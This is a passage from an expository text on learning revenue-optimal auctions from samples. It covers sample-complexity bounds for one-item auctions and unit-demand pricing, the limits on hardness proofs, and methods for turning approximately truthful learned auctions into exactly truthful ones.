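The step from a learner to an algorithm also restricts how a hardness proof can work. An explicit prior can have a million values per item or probabilities of 10⁻³⁰, but a learner comes within ε of the optimum without access to such details. Call a prior coarse if it has polynomially many grid values and its probabilities are multiples of 1/S for a polynomial S. If an algorithm works for coarse priors, it yields a learner, which in turn handles every explicit prior. A proof that up-to-ε optimisation is hard must therefore work for coarse priors. The construction of Liu and colleagues has probabilities of about 10⁻²⁹ for ten items, which are far too small for a coarse prior.

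### What a hardness proof would mean for learning

If up-to-ε optimisation for explicit priors were NP-hard, no efficient learner could exist unless efficient randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP. This would apply to any learning method, not only those that optimise for an empirical prior. More data wouldn't help, because a seller who knows the prior can generate polynomially many draws herself and run the learner on them. The data would be sufficient to learn a near-optimal auction, but the computation would be infeasible.

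With arbitrarily correlated items, by contrast, a linear program finds the best auction in time polynomial in the length of the type list, but a seller needs exponentially many samples to learn enough about the list.

### Cases where learning is already efficient

With one item, the optimisation step is fast. Edith Elkind showed in 2007 how to compute Myerson's ironed virtual values separately for each bidder, in time polynomial in the number S of possible values. Gonczarowski and Weinberg use this to learn an auction within ε of the best in time polynomial in n, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). If a bidder reports a value that never occurred among the draws, the seller rounds it down to the nearest value that did. The auction is exactly DSIC despite the rounding, because a higher report never lowers a bidder's chance of winning and the payments follow Myerson's rule. The method also works for other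 single-parameter bidders, whose value for any outcome is one private number times the amount they receive. One example is an advertiser who values each click equally and competes for slots with different numbers of clicks.

Guo and colleagues show that, for values between 0 and 1, learning the best one-item auction takes about n/ε² draws from each bidder's distribution, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can do with fewer. For ten bidders and ε = 0.01, n/ε² is 100,000. The seller simply runs Myerson's auction for the empirical prior. The proof compares this prior with two slightly shifted versions of the true one, in which values are a little higher or a little lower:

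1. The learned auction earns at least as much under the higher version as under the empirical prior, because Myerson's auction never earns less when values rise.
2. Under the empirical prior, it earns at least the optimum for the lower version, because it is the best auction for the empirical prior and the optimum also never falls when values rise.
3. Both versions are so close to the true prior that moving from either to the truth changes the revenue by only about ε.

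For each fixed ε, a seller who uses only item prices can efficiently learn nearly optimal prices for a unit-demand buyer. Teng and Wang take about m/ε² draws from each distribution and run the 2011 scheme of Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis on the empirical prior. The exponent in that scheme's running time grows like 1/ε⁴, so at ε = 0.1 the bound on the exponent is at least 10,000. The newer scheme of Bowers and colleagues could replace it. Values are at most 1, so revenue is too, and a seller who loses a fraction ε of the best revenue loses at most ε.

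Teng and Wang also explain why fewer draws aren't enough. Suppose each of m items is worth 1 with probability 0.5/m, ½ with probability 1/m, and nothing otherwise. The best prices are ½ for about 39% of the items and 1 for the rest. Now pick a random 39% of the items and, for each one, move probability ε/m from the value 1 to the value ½. The seller should charge ½ for exactly these items, and each mistake costs her revenue of order ε/m. She must therefore detect a relative change of order ε in events that happen about once in m draws, which takes about m/ε² draws.

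Many sellers never see a buyer's value, only whether she accepts a price. If each question offers one item at one price, Teng and Wang need at most about m²/ε³ questions, which they conjecture is the best possible. For ten items and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 questions, compared with 1,000 draws, ignoring constants and logarithms.

In other cases, the learner can nearly match the best available algorithm. Gonczarowski and Weinberg prove that any polynomial-time algorithm that earns a constant fraction of the optimum for explicit priors gives a polynomial-time learner that earns the same fraction, less ε. A seller with one additive buyer can therefore efficiently learn to earn about 40% of the optimum with the simple sales. In a 2021 revision, Gonczarowski and Weinberg add that the scheme of Kothari and colleagues gives a quasi-polynomial learner for the best lottery menu for a unit-demand buyer.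 The table covers values between 0 and 1 and omits logarithmic factors. For the additive buyer, ε is a share of the highest possible revenue.

| What the seller learns | Draws from each distribution | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Best auction of one item to n bidders | n/ε², and no fewer | Polynomial |
| Best item prices for a unit-demand buyer | m/ε², and no fewer | Polynomial for each fixed ε |
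| Best mechanism for a unit-demand buyer | At most m/ε⁴ | Quasi-polynomial for each fixed ε |
| Best mechanism for an additive buyer | At most m²/ε⁴ | Exponential in m with the known methods |

### Making the learned auction exactly truthful

Even if an efficient algorithm existed, the learned auction for several bidders and items would be only approximately BIC. Removing the bidders' remaining small gain from lying is a separate problem that requires additional draws.

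With one buyer, discounting every price on the menu removes the gain from misreporting without further samples, but the buyer's new choice may take a long time to compute. The learned menu may have exponentially many entries, and after the discount the buyer may prefer one that the seller intended for another type. If the seller only has a procedure that returns the outcome for each report, finding that entry may require running the procedure exponentially many times.

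With several bidders, the known conversion is the competition with simulated rivals described earlier, which the seller holds for each bidder before the auction starts. The seller draws several reports and one fewer rival types from that bidder's prior, so that there are as many reports as competitors, counting the real bidder. She then assigns the reports to the competitors to maximize their total expected gain, and charges the real bidder the amount of expected gain that the rivals lose because the bidder is present.

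Suppose there is one rival and two reports, A and B. The real bidder expects to gain 5 if the seller enters report A for her and 5.1 if the seller enters B. The rival gains 1 from A and 3 from B. The real bidder gets A and the rival gets B, because that gives a total gain of 8, while the reverse gives 6.1. To get B, the real bidder would have to pay the 2 that the rival would lose by getting A instead. That is more than the extra 0.1 she would gain, so she cannot benefit from lying.

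The seller keeps most of her revenue only if bidders of nearly every type can find a report in the sample that suits them about as well as reporting their own type. With T equally likely types and ℓ simulated reports, the share of bidders who find no report of their own type is about 0.56 × √(T/ℓ). For 20 items with ten values each, T is 10²⁰, so getting this share down to 1% takes about 3 × 10²³ reports. A report from a similar type might do just as well, but nobody has shown in general that this makes a polynomial number of reports enough. Gonczarowski and Weinberg's main open problem is whether a seller can turn an ε-BIC auction for an independent prior into an exactly BIC one with polynomially many draws and a negligible loss of revenue. She can if each bidder's values all come from one distribution, because symmetry then shrinks the problem.

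The 2019 transformation by Cai and colleagues speeds up the computation but doesn't reduce the number of types. Earlier versions took time polynomial in the product of the bidders' numbers of types, while theirs takes time polynomial in the sum. For ten bidders with 100 types each, the product is 10²⁰ and the sum is 1,000. Their version is faster because it never calculates the expected gains. Someone who doesn't know a coin's probability p of landing heads can still produce an event with probability p² by flipping the coin twice and checking for two heads. A more elaborate procedure of this kind uses only random samples of the gains to choose among reports, with probabilities that depend on the exact expected gains. The resulting assignment is slightly worse than the best one but exactly truthful.

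Payments add a complication because some simulated reports would leave a bidder with a loss. Suppose almost every buyer values an item at 1, a very rare buyer values it at 0, and the seller charges 1. If every buyer had to receive one of the simulated reports, the rare buyer would nearly always get one from the common type and pay 1 for something worthless to her. The seller would have to compensate her with about 1, and every other buyer could then claim to be the rare type, so the seller would earn almost nothing. Cai and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the gains so that a bidder seldom gets a report that harms her much. They suggest that combining their conversion with the structure of independent items might reduce the number of draws.

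*Polynomial Sample Complexity for Blackbox Reductions in Mechanism Design with Additive Bidders* (Maheshwari, 2025), a Princeton senior thesis supervised by Weinberg, addresses a related problem for welfare: turning an algorithm that assigns items well into a truthful auction that assigns them nearly as well. Earlier reductions needed exponentially many draws. Maheshwari proves that polynomially many are enough for additive bidders with independent items if the value distributions are smooth, and conjectures that the smoothness condition is unnecessary. The result doesn't automatically carry over to revenue, because when only welfare matters, the competition can use the bidders' values, which are never negative, and the problem of compensating bidders for losses doesn't arise.

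A polynomial number of draws also doesn't guarantee a fast conversion. Maheshwari counts draws from the prior, not queries to the original algorithm. Cai and colleagues cite a proof that, when there are limits on which items the buyer can receive together, any such conversion for welfare needs exponentially many queries, even with one additive buyer and independent items.
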